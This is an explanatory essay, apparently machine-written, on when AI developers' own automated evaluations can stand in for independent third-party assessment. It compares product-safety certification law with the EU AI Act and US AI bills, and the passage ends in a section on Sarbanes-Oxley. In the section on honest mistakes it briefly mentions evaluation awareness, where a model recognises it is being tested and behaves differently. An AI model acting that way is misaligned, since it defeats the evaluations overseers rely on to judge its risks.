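# When AI developers' own automated evaluations can replace independent third-party assessment

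## What does it mean for AI developers to test their own systems?

AI evaluation is the testing of an AI model to find out what it can do, how it behaves and what harm it could cause. The companies that build the most capable models do most of this testing themselves. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in-house, according to its *System Card* (2026), the safety document released with both models in September. Many countries' rules allow this. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers 136 legal provisions, of which 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party, with some counted in both groups because they offer a choice. Few people repeat the tests afterwards. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) found that 98.2% of the pairings of a model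 with a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) had results reported by only one party.

The results matter because developers use them to make decisions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. OpenAI sets the thresholds, and a group of its own leaders advises on the safeguards. A single company can therefore design the tests, score them and decide what the scores mean.

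### Who is doing the testing

A first-party evaluation is a test that the developer runs on its own system. In a second-party evaluation, the developer hires an outside group to do the testing and sets its terms. A third-party assessment is a judgement by a body that is financially independent of the developer, outside its control, and free to choose its own methods.

Product-safety specialists use "first party" and "second party" differently, which causes trouble when AI rules borrow from product law. *Conformity assessment* (2020), the common vocabulary published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines a second party as someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a buyer. A consultant who acts for the maker and under its control counts as a first party. So when an AI company announces "external testing" by a contractor whose work it controls, a product-safety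 lawyer could fairly call it the company testing itself.

ISO/IEC also distinguish independence, meaning freedom from another organisation's control, from impartiality, meaning objectivity about the outcome. A developer's own test team can't be independent of the developer, but it may still be impartial, and much of the case for trusting in-house tests rests on that possibility. Being a separate organisation isn't enough to make an evaluator independent. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) requires that evaluators can use their own judgement and publish without undue influence, that they can run and repeat the tests, and that they can sustain their work over time. A laboratory that depends on computing credits the developer may withdraw would struggle to meet the last requirement, however honest its staff.

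*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses a system or the organisation behind it, and "verification" for checking whether a specific claim is true. An assessment involves either or both. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. A certificate is a formal statement, issued at the end of such a process, that a named product or organisation meets specified requirements. For example, a score on a virology test is the result of one evaluation. A company's conclusion that its model can't help build a novel weapon is an assessment, which may draw on a dozen evaluations. An auditor would check whether the company ran those evaluations as it described and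 whether they support the conclusion.

### One automated evaluation from start to finish

In an automated evaluation, software presents the tasks, runs the model and scores the output with little human judgement. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, recommends such tests particularly for evaluators short of time, expertise or resources, but notes that they can't meet every objective. One test from the September system card, on designing RNA sequences, shows these steps clearly.

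A developer's test of its own system begins with a claim about what the system can do. Anthropic wanted to know whether Mythos 5.1 could substitute for the experts whose scarcity now holds back the development of novel biological weapons. No software can measure that directly, so the company measured skill at predicting and designing biological sequences, which it describes as a "necessary but insufficient" early indicator. Outsiders can see this indicator but not the others the company considered and dropped.

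The task set came from Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company. The model receives RNA sequences, each with a score from an undisclosed laboratory measurement. It must predict the scores of further sequences and then design new ones that would score highly. Dyno has given the challenge to 57 people since 2018 and has never published the sequences, so the answers are unlikely to be in a model's training data. The developer had less room than usual to make hidden choices, although it still chose Dyno's test over others.

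Developers also choose which version of the model to test. They save many snapshots of a model during training, and some keep a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards. Anthropic ran the RNA test on the final version of Mythos 5.1. For several tests about known weapons, it used scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot because refusals would have lowered the results, though even that snapshot occasionally refused or underperformed. Anthropic reports all this in the card, but readers can't confirm that the snapshot it tested matches the model that customers use.

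The harness is the software around the model during the test: its tools, memory, retries and control logic. For the RNA task, Anthropic gave each model standard scientific software, a graphics processor, two hours of tool use and a million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes). In a second condition, the models also received eight graded reports from earlier attempts and had 24 hours and two million tokens. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure in this condition. The published budgets don't show what the models would have produced with more time, more tokens or better tools.

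Elicitation, the effort to draw out the most a model can do, is harder still to see from outside. Staff may rewrite the instructions, change the settings or let the model try again. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from an international network of AI institutes with ten members, recommends using a few tasks for exploration and roughly 70–80% for tuning, and holding back 20–30% for the reported score. The network considers tuning on the reported tasks one of the most common and consequential mistakes in the field. Anthropic ran each model on the RNA task eight times, with minimal prompting. Only a team's own records can show how hard it tried before the attempts that count, and why it stopped.

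Dyno scored the outputs on how well the model's ranking of the sequences matched the true ranking and on the true performance of the best sequence the model designed. Where no answer key exists, developers often use a second language model as the grader, and NAAIMES advises them to check its marks against human marks on a sample. The developer also chooses the metric. Anthropic added two measures, prediction on the top 5% of sequences and the median design, after finding that they separated recent models better. It rightly kept the older measures for its thresholds, since a company that could change the metric after seeing the results could pass almost any test.

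The log should hold every input, output and action, along with the model version, code version and settings. The public usually gets a summary of it. Anthropic's chart of the RNA results plots individual runs but omits those below the median human score. The company discloses the omission, but readers can't inspect those runs to learn whether the model lacked the skill or the software broke.

Finally, the developer sets the threshold and decides what the results mean. Anthropic set two thresholds, the 75th percentile of the human participants and the best human's score. Mythos 5.1 passed the lower one on both prediction and design. One of its eight attempts at prediction also beat the best human, but the rule uses the average of the attempts, so the model did not pass the higher threshold. It would have passed on prediction if the rule had used the best attempt. The company still concluded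 that the model fell short of the danger level, because human experts had found its ideas unoriginal and its strategic judgement poor. Of all these choices, how much weight the company gave each piece of evidence is the hardest for outsiders to see.

Developers can respond to a high score in different ways. Anthropic decided against general release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its large increase in capabilities. OpenAI reports in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that the model reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that the company released it with much stronger protections.

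### When one test can substitute for another

A developer's test can replace an outsider's when it supports the same decision with about the same chance of error. The two tests can meet this standard without producing identical scores, but using identical software doesn't guarantee that they will.

A change that Anthropic made to a multiple-choice virology test shows why the definition has to include the decision. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version, but they scored 0.55 and 0.59 on the new one. The ranking reversed, though both models beat the human experts' average of 0.221 on both versions. Either version can therefore substitute for the other in determining whether the models beat the experts, but not in determining which model is better at virology.

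To replace an outside assessment, a developer's own evaluation should have the same chance of clearing a dangerous model and the same chance of holding back a safe one. The two errors should be compared separately because their consequences are so different. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an outside laboratory would wrongly clear 2 of every 100 dangerous models. Even with the same software, a developer might clear those 2 and 3 more because its staff stopped probing once the scores looked low enough, so its evaluation could not replace the laboratory's.

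Developers' own testing should be compared with what real third-party evaluators can do. NAAIMES expects these evaluators to be short of resources often, and Brundage and colleagues note that they often lack the access needed to assess risk. A developer with full access and a large computing budget may well make fewer honest mistakes than an outside laboratory would.

### Three ways a developer's result can be wrong

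Honest mistakes are the most ordinary problem when developers test their own systems. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June, and two days later corrected the model's name on figures in three sections and the effort setting at which Fable 5 had done best on one test. Nobody gains from these errors. Honest mistakes also include bugs, faulty graders, badly configured models and missed evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently without the developer noticing. The remedy is good records, repeat runs and a competent second reader, who could be a colleague at the same company.

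Developers can bias a evaluation through motivated choices even when every statement in the report is true. The team may pick the more lenient of two reasonable metrics, or stop trying to draw out a model's capabilities once the score is comfortably below the threshold. Stopping early is especially tempting in tests for dangerous capabilities, because a low score is convenient and less effort tends to produce one. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet launch dates, and add that close-knit groups censor their own doubts. The team may not realize that it is biasing the result. Accurate logs help only if someone without the same incentive reads them and asks about the options the team passed over. Removing the team's discretion before the test works better. The team can fix the method and threshold in advance, which is called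 preregistration and which NAAIMES considers best practice, or let an outsider set them.

A developer can deliberately deceive by falsifying evidence, such as by swapping in a weaker model for the test, deleting bad runs or rewriting a log. Preregistration does little to protect against a company that is willing to lie about following the plan, and colleagues inside the company may be part of the deception. Protection requires evidence that the developer could not have altered, or a test that someone else ran, and it is the most expensive kind of protection. Only the highest of Brundage and colleagues' levels of assurance can rule out material deception, and they judged that level not yet feasible in January 2026.

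Safeguards against fraud are wasted where the real worry is a typing error. It is more dangerous to rely on checks for typing errors where the worry is fraud, because tidy records can make a dishonest result look better.

### Designing, running and checking

Developers and outside parties often share the work of a test. In the RNA evaluation, Dyno supplied the tasks and graded the outputs, while Anthropic ran the models, set the thresholds and drew the conclusion. In a companion test on viral shells, Dyno also let each model submit its predictions only once, so they could not be improved after seeing a score. This prevents one way of gaming the result while leaving the developer in control of the model, but it does not establish which model produced the predictions.

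Governments also split the work of designing and running tests. Adan and colleagues report that in a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, Kenya's AI Safety Institute built tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and prepared test data in Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. They found no record of Kenya running a model. They also identify the opposite arrangement, "execution without design", in which an institute runs tests that others wrote. Across the twelve African evaluation projects they studied, institutions that controlled test design but not the computers, funding and model access were never more than partly independent. The sample is small and concerns poorer institutions, but a wealthy laboratory would be dependent in the same way if its test ran only on a developer's machines.

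Buck, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence. He counts the dangerous-capability tests run by METR, a non-profit evaluator, and the UK's AI Security Institute as generating facts, and METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk as analysing evidence. He finds it odd that papers on auditing, including the one by Brundage and colleagues, so often treat the two as one job, since they require different skills. He also suspects that outsiders should generate only a fairly small share of the facts that matter, and that the company should report the rest.

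If he is right, a developer could keep running most of its own tests while outsiders focused on design and checking. That would deal with many honest mistakes and a good part of the motivated choices. The arrangement is weakest against deception, because an analyst who works from false logs will reach a false conclusion even when reasoning carefully.

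## Which products may makers certify themselves, and where does AI law draw the line?

Lawmakers decided who should test toys, radios and cars long before they faced the same question for AI, and they did not always agree. European toy makers can often certify their own toys, but American toy makers must have an outside laboratory test theirs. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, while European carmakers need approval from a public authority. The EU's AI Act follows the same template as its toy rules, and American legislators are now choosing among similar arrangements for AI.

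### How a product gets the CE mark

EU product laws share a template called the New Legislative Framework. It dates from 2008 and gives legislators standard provisions for each law, including ones on in-house and third-party assessment (European Parliamentary Research Service [EPRS], 2026).

A company that wants to sell a toy car in the EU must meet essential requirements set by law. These describe the result (a small child must not be able to choke on a part) and leave the engineering open. European standards organisations then write harmonised standards, which turn such requirements into measurements, test methods and limits. Manufacturers don't have to follow these standards. If they do, they get a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities presume the product meets the corresponding legal rules, according to the EU's official guide for manufacturers. A company that uses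 its own technical solution has to explain in more detail how it complies.

The company analyses the risks, tests the toy and collects the evidence in a technical file. It completes a conformity assessment, signs a declaration that the toy meets the rules, and puts on the CE mark, which many shoppers probably mistake for official approval. A four-digit number follows the mark if a notified body, an independent organisation designated by an EU state, took part in controlling production. Otherwise the mark looks the same whoever did the assessment.

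The European Union's Decision No 768/2008/EC sets out assessment procedures, called "modules", from which legislators choose. They run from the least to the most stringent. In Module A, the manufacturer draws up the technical file, which must include an adequate analysis of the risks, and declares conformity on its sole responsibility (nlfnorm.cz, *Module A*). In Module B, a notified body examines the design. It may examine a sample of the complete product, or review the documents and test only some essential parts (nlfnorm.cz, *Module B*). Because Module B covers only the design, legislators pair it with another module for production, and the least stringent of these relies on the manufacturer's own control. In Module H, the notified body approves and monitors the manufacturer's quality system, while the manufacturer still tests its own products.

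A notified body's involvement can therefore mean that it tested the product, read about the maker's own tests, or inspected how the maker runs tests. People who call for "third-party assessment" of AI often don't say which of these they want, and the three offer very different protection against a maker that falsifies its results.

The 2008 Decision also lists what legislators should consider when they choose a module: the type of product, the nature of its risks, and whether the procedure would be too burdensome for those risks. The European Commission (2014) described the maker's own assessment as suitable for products of low risk and complexity. The Commission said in a reply to the European Parliament (2026) that it expected to propose a revision of the framework, including its modules, in the third quarter of 2026.

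### How the Cyber Resilience Act sorts products

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law of 2024, applies this menu to software and connected devices. Makers have had to report security problems since 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026), and most of their other duties begin in December 2027. The Act is a useful comparison for AI because its drafters had to sort thousands of kinds of software, most of which no regulator had assessed.

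| Class | Examples | Who assesses the product |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Word processors, games, hard drives | The maker |
| Important, class I | Browsers, password managers, operating systems, routers | The maker, if it fully applies harmonised standards, common specifications or a suitable European certification scheme; otherwise a notified body |
| Important, class II | Firewalls, tamper-resistant chips, software that runs several virtual computers on one machine | A notified body, or a European certification scheme |
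| Critical | Smartcards, smart-meter gateways | A European certification scheme where the Commission has made one mandatory; otherwise as for class II |

When the Commission proposed the law in 2022, it expected about 90% of products to fall into the default class. A product moves up to a stricter class if its main job is to protect other products, or if an attacker who controlled it could harm many other devices or people. For example, a flaw in a popular browser exposes millions of people at once.

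Class I is the most instructive category for AI. The maker of a password manager may assess its own product only if a standard written by someone else defines what a safe password manager is and how to test one. If no such standard exists, or the maker follows only part of it, a notified body must assess the product. The standard takes away much of the maker's freedom to choose tests that favor its product.

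The Act also has an exception for free and open-source software. Makers of such software in either "important" class may use internal control if they publish the technical documentation. Legislators accepted publication in place of an official assessor, presumably because anyone can check the code and documentation for mistakes.

### Radios, children's products and cars

American radio rules let a supplier declare that some parts of a laptop comply, but require outside approval for others. The processor and circuits give off radio noise as a by-product, so the supplier can use a Supplier's Declaration of Conformity for them. The supplier makes sure that the equipment complies, keeps the records, and sends nothing to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) unless the agency requests it. The Wi-Fi transmitter emits radio waves on purpose, so it needs certification. An accredited laboratory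 that the FCC recognises tests it, and a private certification body reviews the results and grants the approval.

The FCC also looks at who the maker is. It keeps a list of companies whose equipment it considers a threat to national security, and those companies can't use the supplier's declaration even for products that would otherwise qualify. This is unusual, because most product laws classify the product alone.

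Congress made outside testing mandatory for children's products in the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008. A product designed mainly for children aged 12 or under must be tested by a laboratory that the Consumer Product Safety Commission has accepted (a few of these laboratories belong to manufacturers, under special conditions). The manufacturer or importer then issues the certificate itself, based on the laboratory's results. Bicycles for adults and for children have much the same brakes, differ mainly in who will ride them, and fall under the same federal safety standard. But the maker of an adult's bicycle can certify it based on its own testing programme, while the maker of a child's bicycle must have it tested by an accepted laboratory.

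The EU has treated toys more leniently than the United States. A toy maker may use internal control if it applies harmonised standards that cover all the relevant hazards. Otherwise, it needs a notified body. Children are equally vulnerable in both places, so risk alone can't explain the difference. European legislators relied on the standard to constrain the maker, while American legislators also wanted someone other than the maker to do the testing.

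American cars are the strongest example of a dangerous product that can be sold without outside approval. Under a 1966 law, carmakers certify that each vehicle meets federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve models before sale. It writes the standards, buys some cars to test, investigates defects and can order recalls. In the EU, a national authority must approve each type of vehicle before sale, usually after a designated technical service has run or witnessed the tests. The authority also checks that the maker can keep producing cars that match the approved type.

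The American system depends on two conditions. First, Congress required NHTSA's standards to be practicable and "stated in objective terms", so a carmaker and the agency should get the same result when they crash the same model into the same barrier. Second, the agency can buy the car from a dealer without the maker's permission, so it can be fairly sure that it is testing the product customers drive.

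### What these laws sort by

Severity of harm matters in all of these laws, but it has less influence than one might expect on which products need outside testing. Cars kill far more people than faulty Wi-Fi transmitters, but in the United States only the transmitter needs certification before sale. Legislators also consider who would be harmed. Outside testing is more common where the victims can't judge the danger or didn't choose it, as with a child on a bicycle or a neighbour whose radio stops working. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the number of other products that a single failure would affect also matters.

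The most common condition for self-certification is an agreed standard. In Europe, makers of toys and class I software need one before they may assess their own products, and American car rules rely on objective tests. Legislators seem less worried about who runs a test when the maker has little say in what the test is.

It also matters whether authorities can catch and undo a mistake after sale. A recall can fix a car's seat belt but can do little about a secret that has leaked from a compromised smartcard, which may be part of why the EU placed smartcards in its strictest class. Finally, legislators have to consider whether there are enough competent assessors, because a product that must be assessed by a notified body can't be sold if no such body is available.

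These criteria are an interpretation of the laws. No legislature applied them as a formula, and lobbying, history and past scandals also shaped the rules. But we can still use the criteria to judge whether AI law follows the pattern of product law.

### Article 43 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk in two main ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, justice, and elections. Annex I lists existing product laws, such as those on toys and medical devices, and an AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product covered by those laws.

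Under Article 43, the provider (the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name) must assess conformity through internal control for every use in Annex III except biometrics. This procedure "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body", according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. The provider checks its own quality management system, examines its technical documentation, and verifies that its design process and its monitoring after sale match the documents. A company that sells software to rank job applicants can do all of this with its own staff.

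Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, follow a rule much like the one for class I software. If the provider has applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own common specifications, it can choose between internal control and a notified body. It must use a notified body if neither exists, or if it has applied the standard only in part. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

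A company that makes password managers loses the right to assess itself when there is no standard, and so does a face-recognition company. Unlike product law, however, AI law lets providers in seven of the eight Annex III areas, including hiring and credit scoring, certify their own systems even though nobody has settled what a good test would be.

Lawmakers explained in the Act's preamble that they were limiting third-party assessment, at least in an initial phase, because professional certifiers had experience with product safety but little with these risks. The shortage of experienced assessors is a fair reason for the limit, but it is not evidence that providers' own assessments are reliable. Under Article 43, the Commission can later extend notified-body assessment to the other seven areas, after considering how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough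 capacity.

Even with a notified body, the provider does most of the testing. The body reviews the quality system and the documentation, and can demand further evidence or tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy the body, it must run adequate tests itself. It gets access to the trained model and its parameters only after exhausting other reasonable means and making a reasoned request. So the Act's stricter route resembles the division of labour that Buck favours, in which the company generates most of the facts and outsiders analyse them, with a right to investigate further when something looks wrong.

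A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, but if a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial. Providers also make the first judgement about whether a system on the Annex III list poses a significant risk. If they conclude that it doesn't, they can treat it as not high-risk, but they must document this conclusion, register the system and show the assessment to authorities on request.

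### What the 2026 Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, did not change Article 43's rules for Annex III systems. It replaced only the article's paragraph on AI inside products, according to the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Its larger effect was to delay the high-risk requirements. They now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027 for AI in Annex I products.

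The preamble to the Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), says that late standards and the slow creation of national assessment systems have made the burden heavier than legislators had expected. If the standards are still missing in December 2027, every provider of high-risk biometric systems will need a notified body, unless the Commission has issued common specifications. Providers of hiring software will keep using internal control either way.

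The new paragraph on products clarifies that a manufacturer does not need a notified body just because its product contains a high-risk AI system. If the product law lets the manufacturer choose whether to use one, it still can, but to go without one it must apply harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Oddly, this means a toy maker needs a full set of AI standards for an AI safety component before it can avoid an outside assessor, while the provider of an AI system that decides who gets a loan can avoid one without applying any.

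The Omnibus also narrowed the range of products these rules cover. If a product needs third-party assessment only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as interference with radio spectrum, that requirement no longer makes its AI component high-risk. Legislators moved machinery to a separate part of Annex I, so the AI Act's requirements apply to it through sector law rather than directly. To ease the shortage of assessors, they allowed notified bodies that already work under the remaining product laws to assess high-risk AI under certain conditions. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

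The Omnibus makes some third-party assessments more independent. Providers can normally choose any notified body, which gives assessors a reason to please their customers. The Omnibus makes the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, responsible for third-party assessments of certain systems, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those inside very large online platforms or search engines. The Commission entrusts the work to a notified body acting on its behalf, and can take the task away if the body does it badly. The provider still pays the notified body. Because so few uses require third-party assessment, the change will mostly matter for biometrics.

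### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Article 43 covers AI systems with particular uses. The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that includes the most capable models. Those rules cover dangers such as a model like Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra helping someone build a weapon. Providers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The Act doesn't require anyone outside the company to take part.

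The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act, or show this another way. Signatories commit to having qualified independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been assessed, or if they fail to find a qualified evaluator despite a proper search, for which the code suggests a public call open for 20 business days. Signatories that fail to find an evaluator must take the extra uncertainty into account when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

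The code requires signatories to get outside evaluations, with two exceptions, but the law behind it does not. The exceptions are sensible, because repeating a full outside evaluation for every minor update would waste scarce expertise, and there are too few evaluators to serve every developer. But the developer is the first to judge whether either exception applies, and a company in a hurry has some reason to search less hard for an evaluator. The signatory also appoints the evaluator. If it sets the terms of the work as well, the result is closer to a second-party evaluation than to a third-party assessment.

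### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must describe how they use third parties to assess such risks and, before releasing a new model, report how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by reporting that fact. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required a yearly independent audit. The legislature dropped that requirement, as well as an audit requirement in a 2025 law on companion chatbots.

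One explanation for why these audits kept disappearing comes from business groups opposing one of the bills. They wrote that the AI auditing ecosystem was "virtually non-existent", with no common procedures and no rules for auditors' conduct. The committee took this as a sign that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit, by what standards, and with what independence. EU lawmakers gave a similar reason for internal control.

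Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in September 2026 to fill that gap, the trade publication CIO Dive reported. SB 813 sets out how outside organisations can assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. In the version of SB 813 that the committee examined in July, a seven-member commission would write a minimum standard for compliance with state law and an advanced standard for systems that go well beyond it. Specially designated auditors, called independent verification organisations, would judge whether a system meets the advanced standard. Failing to meet either standard would not by itself make a company liable. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people can't know enough to set standards for medicine, finance, transport and everything else, though the bill did provide for working groups and outside consultation.

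AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, gives the March 2026 text of the other bill, six months before the signing. That version barred auditors from having any financial interest in the company they audit beyond the fee. They could not audit a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months, or take a job there in the 12 months after the audit. They had to keep supporting documents for at least 10 years. These are real protections, but an auditor who depends on one large client's fees could satisfy all of them.

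Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. The March text of AB 1405 defined a covered audit as one that another state law requires, and the committee found in July that California had not yet enacted any such requirement. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, told CIO Dive that she saw California's framework as a first step towards a system with more required or expected audits.

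New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, resembles SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. It lets developers decide whether to use outside assessors.

Illinois went further in May 2026, when its legislature passed SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year for an independent compliance audit. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and Governor JB Pritzker signalled that he would sign it. The auditors get access to all the materials they reasonably need, and their report must cover the developer's internal controls, any material deviations from the law, and the auditors' own conflicts of interest. The developer publishes a high-level summary.

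But an auditor under SB 315 judges the developer against the law and the developer's own framework. If the framework sets a lenient threshold, a developer that follows it should pass. The audit would therefore help much more with a company that skips or misreports promised tests than with one that promised too little.

### Federal bills

Congress had passed none of the main federal proposals by 4 December 2026. One of them, the Great American AI Act, is a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. It would require large frontier developers to retain a licensed independent verification organisation twice a year. Unlike the Illinois audit, the draft's audit would also cover whether the developer's framework is adequate and how well it monitors and reduces risks. A federal centre would license the organisations, set their conflict-of-interest rules,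 and suspend or remove any that broke the rules.

Trahan's FRONTIER Act would require developers to embed outside evaluators in their development process, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, September 2026). "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026), in the newsletter Transformer, compares a revised version of the act with two newer proposals. All three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but the FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest of the three to European approval of cars because it would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies.

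If any of these bills passes, the law would require some form of outside assessment nationwide, but much would remain undecided. An evaluator embedded in the company may see far more than a laboratory that receives a finished model, and can notice when staff stop testing early. But without an agreed standard, two evaluators with the same access could reach opposite conclusions about whether the model is safe to release.

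### What the companies have promised

The leading developers now support outside assessment more openly than many legislators do. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a qualified third party should test powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He compared AI to cars, airplanes and drugs, and used the Federal Aviation Administration as his model for a regulator. The car comparison is a little awkward, because cars are the standard example of a dangerous product that American law lets manufacturers certify themselves, without prior approval.

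The policy framework that Anthropic released with the essay is more specific, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Evaluators would see the unredacted risk report and have access to the developer's most capable models. They would publish a review stating whether they disagree with the developer's main conclusions. The framework also proposes government or pooled funding, so that evaluators don't depend on any one developer. That proposal goes beyond the independence rules in the March text of AB 1405, which allowed the audited company to pay the auditor's fee.

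In September several companies made more proposals within days of each other. Amodei called for embedded teams with "employee-like access" that could verify whether a company keeps its safety commitments. OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act and welcomed California's new laws, but said it would prefer a federal requirement for technical assessments. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, suggested that American and Chinese developers test each other's models before release. A rival would have the skill and the computers to do this, and it would be independent in the ISO/IEC sense because it is outside the developer's control. But it would not be impartial, because it would profit from its competitor's delay.

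Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment, Rubio-Licht wrote, citing CNN. The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Such a body could supply the agreed tests that most AI law lacks. It could also let the largest developers write the tests their own models must pass, a risk that would depend largely on who else had a vote.

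For now these are offers and conversations, and a company can withdraw from them. Bogen told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She listed measurement standards, a way to report failed checks to people outside the company, and a duty to fix the problems. A developer can release a model even if it fails a voluntary evaluation. European product law already has a version of the duty to fix problems, because a maker that needs a notified body's certificate can't lawfully sell the product without it.

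Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (NPR, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are nevertheless expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) explains that it remains very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and that there is little agreement on which risks matter most. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a missing standard is a reason to bring in a notified body. But for AI, the outside body would have no agreed test either, and would have to defend its choice of method much as the developer would.

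## What happened when makers certified their own products?

Most of the evidence on self-certification is unfavourable to makers, though some of it is weaker than it looks. It comes from investigations of failures and from comparisons that were not well controlled. An ideal study would take similar products, let half the makers certify their own, send the other half to an outside body, and count the dangerous products in each group. Regulators rarely create such a comparison because the law usually assigns a whole type of product to one route or the other.

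### Electrical goods with the CE mark

In 2022 the TIC Council, an association of about 100 testing, inspection and certification companies, collected 120 electrical products from seven EU countries. The makers themselves had declared these products safe. According to Nemko, a Norwegian testing company, a laboratory independent of the council then tested them against the safety clauses of the harmonised standards, checking for problems such as overheating and poor insulation. It found that 85 of the 120 failed, and 28 had faults that could put someone in hospital, cause permanent injury or start a fire. BMTA, a British trade body for testing laboratories, adds that the share with dangerous faults had risen from 17% in 2012 to 23%, and the share with any fault had risen by 15 percentage points.

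The council's members earn money when makers use outside testers, so it had a clear interest in the result. Using an unaffiliated laboratory guards against false results but not against a biased choice of products. Intertek (2023), another testing company, concluded from the study that unsafe self-declared products seem to be getting more common. The rise in dangerous faults is weak evidence for that, because even in a random sample of 120 products, chance alone could move the 23% figure by seven or eight points either way.

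We also can't learn much from the failure rate of self-declared goods without the rate for certified goods from the same shops. Even that comparison would have a selection problem. In the United States, federal rules don't require outside certification for most electrical goods, but many retailers refuse to stock products without it, according to the CPSC, the consumer-product regulator. Careful makers who want to sell through those retailers get certified, so uncertified goods come disproportionately from makers who couldn't pass or who sell through outlets that don't require certification. If uncertified extension cords fail more often, laboratory testing may explain the difference, or certified cords may come from better companies.

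Official European figures don't solve this problem. Intertek reports 2,117 alerts about dangerous products in the EU's warning system in 2022. Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many products were on sale, and the system also carries alerts about cars, which public authorities approve before sale. The European Commission coordinated joint tests that year of magnetic toys, baby strollers, travel adaptors and other goods. In such campaigns, authorities generally look for products they already suspect, which helps them find dangerous ones but makes the results a poor basis for estimating how common they are.

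Brundage and colleagues are more positive about the CE system. They note that makers are legally responsible for their declarations, retailers ask for the paperwork, insurers consider it when setting prices, and authorities can order recalls. These pressures work best on an established company with a reputation and assets to lose, and much less well on an online seller who can disappear and return under another name. In April 2022 the Commission launched a web crawler to find banned products still for sale, which suggests that sales bans often fail online. A leading AI developer is much more like the established company, but it doesn't yet have a harmonised standard to test against.

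### Small companies that assess their own controls

Company accounting offers a cleaner comparison of self-assessment with and without an outside check. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law of 2002, requires managers of public companies to assess their internal controls, the procedures that prevent errors and fraud in the accounts. Section 404(b) also requires larger companies to get an independent auditor's opinion on those controls. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted companies with less than $75 million of shares held by outside investors. GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013), a report by Congress's audit agency, examined this exemption.

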